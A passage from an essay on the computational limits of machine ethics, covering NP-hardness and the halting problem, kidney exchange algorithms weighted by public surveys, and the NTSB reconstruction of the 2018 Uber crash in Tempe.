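Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He focuses on exact solutions and counts a method as efficient only if it is fast on every input. By this demanding standard, the conclusion is sound if NP-hard problems have no fast general method, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Stenseke also discusses several reasons to doubt that a machine needs to be perfect in this sense.

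The proofs are worst-case results, and almost all practical cases may be easy. For example, kidney exchange programmes routinely solve an NP-hard matching problem. But emergencies are unusual, so a planner's speed on ordinary trips doesn't reliably predict its speed in a crash.

Small inputs often cause no difficulty either. In one second, the processor can evaluate every ordered plan for up to eleven available actions, and the medical robot has only four. But the number of actions depends on how the designer describes them. "Pull the driver out" may be one action or fifty separate arm movements. A coarse description keeps the search small, but it may leave out the best option, such as pulling the driver out through the other door.

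Sometimes the difficulty is confined to one part of the input, and the problem is easy as long as that part stays small. Computer scientists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. Loading the ambulance in the earlier example is one such problem. If the ambulance can carry 500 kilograms and there are 100 possible items, each weighing a whole number of kilograms, trying every load would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A program can instead work out the most useful load for every weight limit from 1 to 500 kilograms, first using only the first item, then the first two, and so on. Each new item takes 500 steps, for a total of about 50,000. The method is slow only for weight limits far larger than any real ambulance's. In Bayesian networks, the quantity that must stay small is a measure of how tangled the links are.

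A designer can also settle for an approximate solution guaranteed to be within a stated distance of the best one. For the ambulance, a program can choose items in descending order of usefulness per kilogram until the next one doesn't fit, then compare this load with the single most useful item. The better of the two is always at least half as useful as the best possible load. Slower methods can bring the guarantee as close to 100 per cent as the designer likes.

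Stenseke sets approximation aside mainly because someone would have to justify the gap between an approximate solution and the best one. This is a real difficulty, since a method guaranteed to achieve at least 99 per cent of the optimum could allow five avoidable deaths when a rescue service could save 500 people. But refusing to approximate also needs justification, because an exact solution is useless if it arrives after the deadline.

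Some problems are also hard to approximate, which is a stronger reason for pessimism. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any unwatched child may get into mischief. In the general version of this problem, finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard. Even determining whether any good result is possible is PSPACE-hard, which rules out a guaranteed approximation.

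The remaining alternative is to look for a permissible action instead of the best one, which is all that many moral theories require. The machine could use satisficing, which means taking the first option that passes a set threshold. If one plan in a hundred is permissible, a machine that tries plans at random will find one after about 100 attempts on average, whether there are a thousand plans or a trillion. The chance that it finds none in 1,000 attempts is about one in 23,000.

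However, a threshold does not make the search easy when permissible plans are rare. Suppose the ambulance only needs a load with a usefulness of at least 800. If a program could always tell quickly whether any load reaches a given threshold, it could find the highest achievable score on a scale from 0 to 1,000 with ten such questions, halving the range each time. Finding the best load is NP-hard, so meeting a threshold must also be hard in general. The difficulty also depends on how the threshold is defined. If a plan is permissible only when no other plan is better, finding a permissible plan is the same as finding the best one. If a plan is permissible whenever it contains no forbidden action, a program can check it by reading it once.

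Stenseke points out that a machine could satisfy a rule against harming others by doing nothing. That works for a chatbot or a parked car, but a car travelling towards a pallet at 50 kilometres an hour doesn't have that option, and every manoeuvre available to it may put someone at risk.

### The halting problem and the deadline

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues for a more radical limit on machines that have learned their moral principles from data. The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would loop for ever if the checker predicted that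 it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong either way.

Passamonti applies this to an armed drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone has already decided to strike an enemy base when civilians gather nearby. It must now work out whether a new action would be consistent with all three commitments, and it will carry out the strike unless it reaches a new decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. He argues that Turing's proof makes such a machine impossible, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. He holds that a moral agent must decide in all circumstances and within the time available, and concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

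The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because it concerns only a checker that works for all programs. Engineers can often prove that a particular program stops. Passamonti thinks that learned moral knowledge prevents this because people can't understand it. But a simple neural network that classifies images performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size, so it is certain to produce an answer even if nobody can explain that answer.

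Suppose a timer interrupts the drone's reasoning at a two-second deadline and makes it abort the mission. The combined program then always stops, whatever the reasoning part does, so the Moral Checking Machine has nothing left to predict. The danger in the thought experiment came from the default action, which the designer chose. With a different default, such as aborting, the civilians would be spared even if the reasoning never finished.

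Passamonti could object that aborting because time has run out isn't a moral decision, since the essay maintains that an agent isn't acting morally if it merely lets an earlier choice run its course. The objection has some force, because a drone that aborted every time would hardly count as a moral reasoner. But it no longer depends on the halting problem, and it also applies to people. A soldier with standing orders to hold fire when in doubt relies on a default too. Passamonti only assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, and some people freeze under pressure.

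The deadline narrows the question to whether the drone will finish its reasoning within two seconds. This is decidable for any given scene, because an engineer can run the program for two seconds and see. Checking every scene the drone might meet is also possible in principle, as long as its sensors can deliver only finitely many different inputs in that time. The only remaining difficulty is the number of inputs, which may be astronomically large. The essay describes moral reasoning as computationally intractable because of the halting problem, but the halting problem is undecidable. More time or a faster processor can help with an intractable problem but not with an undecidable one.

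### What intractability means for a moral theory

A moral theory may seem defective if it requires people to perform the best action when nobody can compute it in time. One answer relies on a distinction the philosopher Eugene Bales drew in 1971 between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A consequentialist can hold that the best outcome makes an action right and still recommend choosing by a simple rule. Peter Railton later drew a similar distinction. The philosophy paper *Deontology* explains that he separated "objective" consequentialism, a view about which action is right, from the "subjective" view that people should always try to work out which action would do the most good.

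*Consequentialism and decision procedures* (Ord, 2005) examines this answer in detail. On this view, consequentialism recommends whichever way of deciding leads to the best outcome, which Ord notes might even mean not calculating at all. For example, the designers of the medical robot could give it a fixed order: fire, collar, driver, call. If a full search takes so long that the fire spreads, a consequentialist should prefer the fixed order. Intractability is then a reason to avoid the full search, but not a reason to change the criterion for the best action.

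The designers still need to know which procedure is best, which also depends on consequences, and there are far more possible programs than plans. Computer scientists call a program bounded optimal if it gives the best results a given machine can reach in the time it has. Finding that program exactly may be harder than the original problem. But unlike the robot, which has only seconds, the designers can spend months comparing a few candidates in simulation.

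A rule's past success doesn't justify trusting it without comparing it with other rules. Stenseke calls such trust "optimistic conservatism". A poor convention can last indefinitely if nobody gains by breaking it alone, so a convention's survival doesn't prove that it is better than the alternatives.

Less computing power doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each gains by betraying the other. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both have a reason to betray in the last round. Cooperating in round 99 then can't earn cooperation in round 100, so both have a reason to betray in round 99 too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable between players whose memory is too small to count the rounds.

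Lack of information, as well as lack of computing power, is an obstacle to applying a consequentialist criterion. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea of the total consequences of their actions. In his best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. More computing power wouldn't have helped the bandit, because the information didn't exist yet. Consequentialists often answer that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so people can ignore them and compare only the foreseeable ones. Lenman doubted that anyone is entitled to assume this. If he is right, Stenseke's use of an oracle leaves out a problem more serious than any of the counts in the table, since even choosing between two single actions requires information that nobody has.

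Stenseke proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which states that moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral cognition are subject to the limits of tractable computation. The thesis is partly a hypothesis about human psychology, though Stenseke admits that any lessons for human morality rest on speculative assumptions. It is also a standard for moral theories, under which a theory meant to guide people or machines should only set them problems they can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. This is a reasonable demand on a decision procedure, but it has much less force against a criterion of rightness, because followers of Bales do not claim that anyone can calculate the right action on the spot.

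Stenseke also suggests using the thesis to decide when to blame an agent. If someone acts wrongly, an observer can ask whether the person had the resources to do better. A driver who had one second to react may have a good excuse. The question is more complicated for an automated car. The company that designed it can fairly say that no program could have searched through every plan in one second, but it can't use that excuse for choosing a bad default, because it had years to design the software.

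## Kidney exchange: a hard problem that is solved, with weights taken from surveys

Kidney exchange programmes use software to decide which patients get a transplant. The problem is NP-hard, but the software finds exact solutions, partly because it has days to compute rather than seconds. Researchers have also tried to give it moral weights based on surveys of the public.

### Cycles, chains and a limit of three

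Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. Two such pairs can help each other if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. More pairs can take part if each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient, a loop that computer scientists call a cycle. A chain starts with a donor who has no patient of their own and gives to a patient in one of the pairs, whose donor then gives to someone else. *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (Farina, Dickerson and Sandholm, 2017) reports that exchanges accounted for around 10 per cent of kidney transplants from living donors in the United States.

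A donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney, and nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so hospitals carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) estimates that a cycle of five pairs would need almost ten operating rooms and between 15 and 30 doctors. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

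Their paper includes a small example with five pairs, here called A to E. An arrow means one pair's donor can give to the other pair's patient.

**A ⇄ B ⇄ C ⇄ D → E → A**

A cycle through all five pairs would give every patient a kidney. If cycles are limited to three pairs, the only possible ones are A–B, B–C and C–D. The best choice is A–B and C–D, which gives four transplants. A program that picked B–C first would get only two, because A, D and E can't form a cycle among themselves.

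The number of cycles grows quickly with the size of the pool. In pools that Abraham and colleagues simulated from US data, 1,000 patients formed an average of 3.3 million cycles of two or three pairs, and 5,000 patients formed 360 million.

The limit on cycle length makes the problem hard. A fast method exists if only two-pair cycles are allowed. Another exists if cycles can have any length, because the program then only has to assign donors to patients. Abraham and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed limit of three or more.

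### How the program proves it has the best answer

The program has to select the cycles that give the most transplants without using any pair twice. Standard commercial software, which had to load every cycle at once, ran out of memory on five of the ten simulated pools with 900 patients and on all ten with 1,000. Abraham and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a small share of the cycles and adds others only if they might improve the result.

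The program tests whether it can stop by assigning each pair a value. Suppose it has considered only the cycles A–B and C–D and found four transplants. It can assign 1 to each of A, B, C and D and 0 to E, for a total of 4. It then looks for a missing cycle that would give more transplants than the sum of its members' values. The only missing cycle is B–C, which gives two transplants and has a total value of 2. So no permitted cycle gives more transplants than its total value. Since no pair can be in two cycles, no selection can give more than four transplants, and the program has proved that its answer is the best without adding B–C.

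This method keeps memory use low in large pools. For a pool of 5,000 patients, the program held about 400,000 cycles at a time, roughly one in 900 of the total, and searched for useful cycles it was missing.

Sometimes the calculation selects a fraction of a cycle, which no hospital can carry out. The program then splits the problem into one version that includes the cycle and one that excludes it. In the worst case, it must keep splitting, and the number of versions grows exponentially. With the simulated kidney data, the program rarely had to go back and try the other version.

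Abraham and colleagues solved pools of 10,000 patients exactly on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. Their chart of average running times goes up to 4,000 seconds, or a little over an hour. The Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange, adopted their program in December 2006 and ran it every two weeks.

### Why the worst case didn't get in the way

The proof of NP-hardness relies on artificial pools whose cycles interlock. Real pools have a structure that makes the problem easier. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, in *Efficient Kidney Exchange*, found that allowing three-way exchanges as well as two-way ones substantially increases the number of transplants, while longer exchanges add less. In the simulations by Abraham and colleagues, limiting cycles to three pairs almost never reduced the number of transplants compared with no limit. The program could therefore use the fast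 method for unlimited cycles to calculate an upper bound on transplants, and stop as soon as it found a set of permitted exchanges that matched it.

Even two-pair cycles alone did well in large pools. With 10,000 patients, they gave an average of 5,470 transplants, about 2 per cent fewer than the 5,590 from cycles of any length. With 100 patients, the averages were 40 and 53, so using only two-pair cycles could lose up to a quarter of the transplants. But a pool that small has only a few thousand short cycles, so an exact search is easy.

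Kidney exchange is therefore a real moral problem that is NP-hard but solvable in practice, though it is weaker evidence against the four-step argument. An exchange that runs its software every two weeks can easily wait an hour for an answer, while the car with the pallet has one second. The researchers could also study the structure of kidney pools in advance and build their program around it.

Abraham and colleagues rejected approximate solutions because any lost transplant could mean an avoidable death. But an exact solution is optimal only for the data the program receives, and last-minute tests often show that a matched donor and patient are incompatible. The matching the program selects may therefore not produce the most transplants, a problem that better data would help to fix but a faster processor wouldn't.

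### Turning public opinion into weights

So far, every patient has counted equally. Suppose pair A withdraws. C can then swap with B or D, and either swap gives two transplants. A standard program might choose either, depending on technical details unrelated to the patients. Most real exchanges use weights, which a committee often sets ad hoc.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get weights from the public instead. They asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Among the characteristics it ought to consider, age got 80 mentions, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use got 53, general health got 44, and dependents got 18. The researchers kept only the top three. The instructions had given age as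 an example, which probably raised its count.

Dropping the other features greatly reduced the number of comparisons for people to judge. Three features with two values each make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible comparisons. Using all eight features that more people wanted to include than exclude would have made 256 kinds of patient and 32,640 comparisons.

In the second survey, 289 people made all 28 comparisons, choosing each time which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Before diagnosis, each had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that a participant prefers one patient to another is the first patient's score divided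 by the sum of both scores.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, rarely drank, no other problem | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no other problem | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no other problem | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
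| 70, drank heavily, no other problem | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second, because 1 divided by 1.236 is 0.81. The scores measure how consistently people prefer one patient to another. Nearly everyone can share a preference that is very slight, so it doesn't follow from the scores that saving the first patient is four times as important.

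Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one number for each feature. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (Multiplying these numbers shows that the paper prints some of the resulting scores next to the wrong patients.) Multiplying the numbers is equivalent to adding weights on a logarithmic scale. The model ranks patients in the same order as the table and gives them similar scores, so the participants' combined choices show little sign that these three features interact.

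### Why the weights only break ties

The adapted program runs twice. The first run counts every patient equally and finds the highest possible number of transplants. The second considers only matchings with that number and picks the one with the highest total score. If B's patient is 70 with no other problem and D's patient is a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had skin cancer, C swaps with B, because B's patient scores 0.070 and D's scores 0.036.

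The program gives the number of transplants lexical priority over the scores, so the weights only decide between options with equal numbers of transplants. Freedman and colleagues had a good reason for this limit, because their survey never asked anyone to choose between saving one patient and saving several others. If the program maximised the total score, one patient of the most favoured kind would outweigh 361 of the least favoured kind, a trade-off that no participant had endorsed.

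The limit also makes errors in the weights less serious. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping only the order, the program matched each kind of patient about as often as before. The exact numbers could still change the result in a particular case, though such cases made little difference in the simulations. For example, a matching with one patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom beats a matching with two from the second row under the original scores, but loses to it under the evenly spaced ones.

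Weights used only to break ties can't reduce the number of transplants in any one matching run, but they can greatly reduce a particular patient's chance of ever getting one. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The program matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall, with or without weights. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without weights, but with them the most favoured kind had nearly twice the chance of the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

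Freedman and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept and didn't recommend using their weights. They wrote that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff. Computing time is not the obstacle to including more moral features. The weights require a second run, but additional features would only change the patients' scores, without adding any cycles to the search.

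### Do people give the same answer twice?

Asking each survey question only once assumes that people would give the same answer next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six comparisons in every session, varying the order of the patients and features so that participants would be less likely to notice. They analysed responses from 52 people in the larger of their two studies.

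When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, participants chose that patient more than 99 per cent of the time. In three controversial comparisons, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on average. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants split 53 to 47 per cent, and a person who answered this comparison twice would give different answers about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

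People changed their answers most when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This was the clearest pattern, and the number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Changed answers in close cases make it harder to estimate weights, because those cases provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

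Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from the modelling. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent of comparisons.

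Random changes of mind should largely cancel out in a survey of several hundred people, so the ranking in the table may be more stable than any one participant's answers. Designers of a tool that imitates a particular doctor can't rely on this averaging and would have to ask the doctor the same questions several times.

### How people say they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Most said that giving weights to features described their thinking well, but when asked about the weights, they could say only which features mattered more. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant.

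Half the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. Some cared whether a patient had dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, since they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others described interactions, such as counting dependent children only if they were young. A fixed weight per child or per year can't represent any of these rules. Freedman and colleagues' survey couldn't have detected the thresholds, because each feature had only two values.

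A designer can fix some of these problems by redefining the features. "Has dependents" can replace the number of dependents, and the weights can stay additive. Other rules are harder to repair. One interviewee compared the years of life gained first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years:

- Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
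- Patient Y would gain 16 years and has one.
- Patient Z would gain 12 years and has two.

Y takes priority over X, because the years are close and Y has a dependent. Z takes priority over Y for the same kind of reason. But X takes priority over Z, because a difference of eight years is not close. No set of scores can reproduce these three choices, since Y would need a higher score than X, Z higher than Y, and X higher than Z. The rule works well enough for a person comparing two patients, but an exchange program needs a score for every patient in the pool.

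Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, the usual choice in this field, don't accurately capture how people make moral decisions. Twenty interviews can show that some people reason in ways these models miss, but not how common this is, and people don't always describe their own thinking accurately. A model can also predict choices well while misrepresenting the reasoning behind them. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, models trained on individual participants predicted about 90 per cent of those participants' choices.

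The interviewees had no deadline, yet they ignored small differences between patients and sometimes decided a difficult case on a single feature. As Simon would have expected, people limit how many considerations they weigh even when they have time to weigh them all.

Language models are another possible source of judgements. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several of them kidney choices that researchers had already put to people. The models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed over dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. In 14 comparisons, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the models in the same analysis did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could. Further training on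 a small number of human answers made them more like people, but didn't fully reproduce human indecision. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. A designer who used these models instead of a survey would have got cheap and consistent answers that hid how much people disagree.

### Helping a surgeon at three in the morning

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, defend using surveyed judgements to help doctors. They describe a transplant surgeon who had to get up at 3 a.m. after a car crash killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because it was becoming less likely to work. He was half asleep, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue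 that these committees often meet too briefly to review all the information or hear every member.

They propose asking people beforehand which features matter, collecting their judgements about many cases, and training a program to predict what they would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. The program would then show the surgeon what he would probably choose if he were rested and knew the facts. Time pressure is a reason to use a machine here, because people have done the moral thinking before the emergency and the program only has to apply it, like the saved rules in Stenseke and Balkenius's simulation.

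The prediction is most useful when the surgeon's calm judgement would be clear and only tiredness or favouritism might distort it. In close cases, his calm judgement might change from one week to the next, and an accurate program would report a near tie. The program would also miss anything its designers had left out, such as a patient's recent decision to refuse surgery.

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to Use AI Ethically for Ethical Decision-Making*, think a related system could make ethical decisions more transparent if it assists people rather than replacing them. They point out that an AI system can't take part in the human process of justifying a decision to a patient. The public also seems to want AI in a supporting role. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with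 substantial human oversight.

However, the surgeon has only minutes to check the program's recommendation. If he can't read the charts in that time, he may simply accept it. One interviewee saw this as an advantage, because he could follow the computer's answer without feeling guilty. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the surgeon check the program's ranking of his patients against their charts during the day and correct it before a kidney becomes available.

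## The 2018 Tempe crash: when more sensor data does not bring a decision in time

The transplant surgeon had a few minutes to choose a patient, but an automated car may have only a few seconds to decide, and its software can use nearly all of that time working out what is on the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

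The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had plenty of data. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It recorded no sensor failures during the trip. A radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and nothing stood between her and the car.

### The last six seconds

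The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was usually given the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions and treated it as a new object.

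| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (km/h) | Classification | Prediction and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
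| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
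| 0.02 | 63 | Bicycle | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |

Herzberg was crossing from left to right the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed, so the additional sensor data left it with less information about where she was heading.

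The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make an impact less severe. The car slowed somewhat in the last two seconds, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

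Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and made the software keep an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. It also added jaywalking to the goals a pedestrian could have. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix on the crash that had prompted it, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle other emergencies. But it suggests that the existing sensors had gathered enough information to prevent this crash.

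### Two metres for every tenth of a second

At 72 kilometres an hour, a car travels 20 metres a second, so it travels another two metres for every extra 100 milliseconds of processing. Police tests at the site showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would stop it from 72 kilometres an hour in about 22 metres.

If the software starts braking 22 metres from a pedestrian and the brakes respond instantly, the car just stops in time. The next table shows what happens if the software starts braking later.

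| Extra processing time | Road used | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 m | The car stops in time |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 m | 31 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 48 km/h |
| 1 second | 20 m | 68 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay adds the most to the impact speed because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. It covers the first metres too quickly to slow down much there.

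In Tempe, the software's limits on braking meant that it had to decide earlier. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase the braking only gradually, so reaching that maximum took 1.4 seconds. Under these limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 kilometres an hour, so the software would have had to start braking 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The gentler braking added 20 metres to the stopping distance, as much as a one-second delay in computing would have added.

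When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 to stop with full braking. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit Herzberg if it had braked immediately, but much more slowly. The car travelled nearly 19 of those 22 metres during the one-second delay.

Weighing moral considerations would have added very little to the delay in Tempe. The modest processor from the pallet example could weigh 1,000 features and every pair of them for two manoeuvres in about two milliseconds, during which the car moves four centimetres. The software in Tempe took 4.4 seconds to predict a collision, during which the car travelled about 85 metres. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that a slow processor caused this delay, and in the records the software revises its predictions within a tenth of a second. The crash is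 good evidence that time budgets matter, but it does not support limiting the number of moral features.

### The safety driver and the company

Both the software and the safety driver's inattention contributed to the crash. Uber had put the driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

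The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests. The agency aims to prevent accidents and does not determine legal liability. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

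People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves. Uber's precautions against this were weak. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so its engineers could have anticipated this kind of accident.

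Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Adding a second set of sensors could therefore have made both sets less reliable. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

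Volvo simulated what the factory system would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes these results optimistic. But a British research centre tested a real Volvo with a moving dummy and found that it either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

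The crash was a failure of perception and design, not a moral dilemma. The software never had to choose between Herzberg and somebody else, and moral weights would not have helped while it was predicting that she would stay out of the car's way. The moral choices came earlier, such as when the engineers added the one-second delay. They accepted a greater risk of braking too late in return for fewer unnecessary emergency stops, and they relied on one person to guard against that risk.

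### Why free information should help

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at evidence before choosing, if the evidence takes no time or other resources to obtain and use. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. This well-known theorem in decision theory counts against concluding from Tempe that more inputs make decisions harder. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

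The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the evidence, the agent must pick one action for every result the observation might have had. With the evidence, it can pick the best action for each result separately, and it can still pick the same action every time if it likes. Let *V*(*a*, *e*) be the expected utility of action *a* given result *e*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

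Σ<sub>*e*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*a*, *e*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *V*(*a*, *e*).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

Suppose a car's software detects a dark shape in its lane that has a 20 per cent chance of being a person and an 80 per cent chance of being a plastic bag. Hitting a person counts as 100 points of harm and braking hard counts as 5, because the car behind might run into this one. Driving on has an expected harm of 20 points, which is more than 5, so the software should brake.

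Suppose the software also gets a free reading from another sensor that correctly identifies people and bags 90 per cent of the time. The reading indicates a person in 26 per cent of cases, and the software brakes. In the other 74 per cent, it indicates a bag, and the chance of a person is only 2.7 per cent. Driving on then has an expected loss of 2.7 points, compared with 5 for braking, so the software drives on. The extra reading lowers the overall expected loss from 5 points to 3.3.

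A less accurate sensor would not harm an ideal agent. If the sensor were right only 70 per cent of the time, a reading of "bag" would still leave a nearly 10 per cent chance that the object was a person, so the software would brake whatever the reading was, and the expected loss would stay at 5 points. On this view, there is never a reason to limit what a machine can sense, as long as sensing and processing take no time or other resources.

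### When a reading costs time, or the model is wrong

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Good's own proviso that the cost of "collecting and using" the evidence must be small enough to ignore. This condition often fails for a car moving at 20 metres a second.

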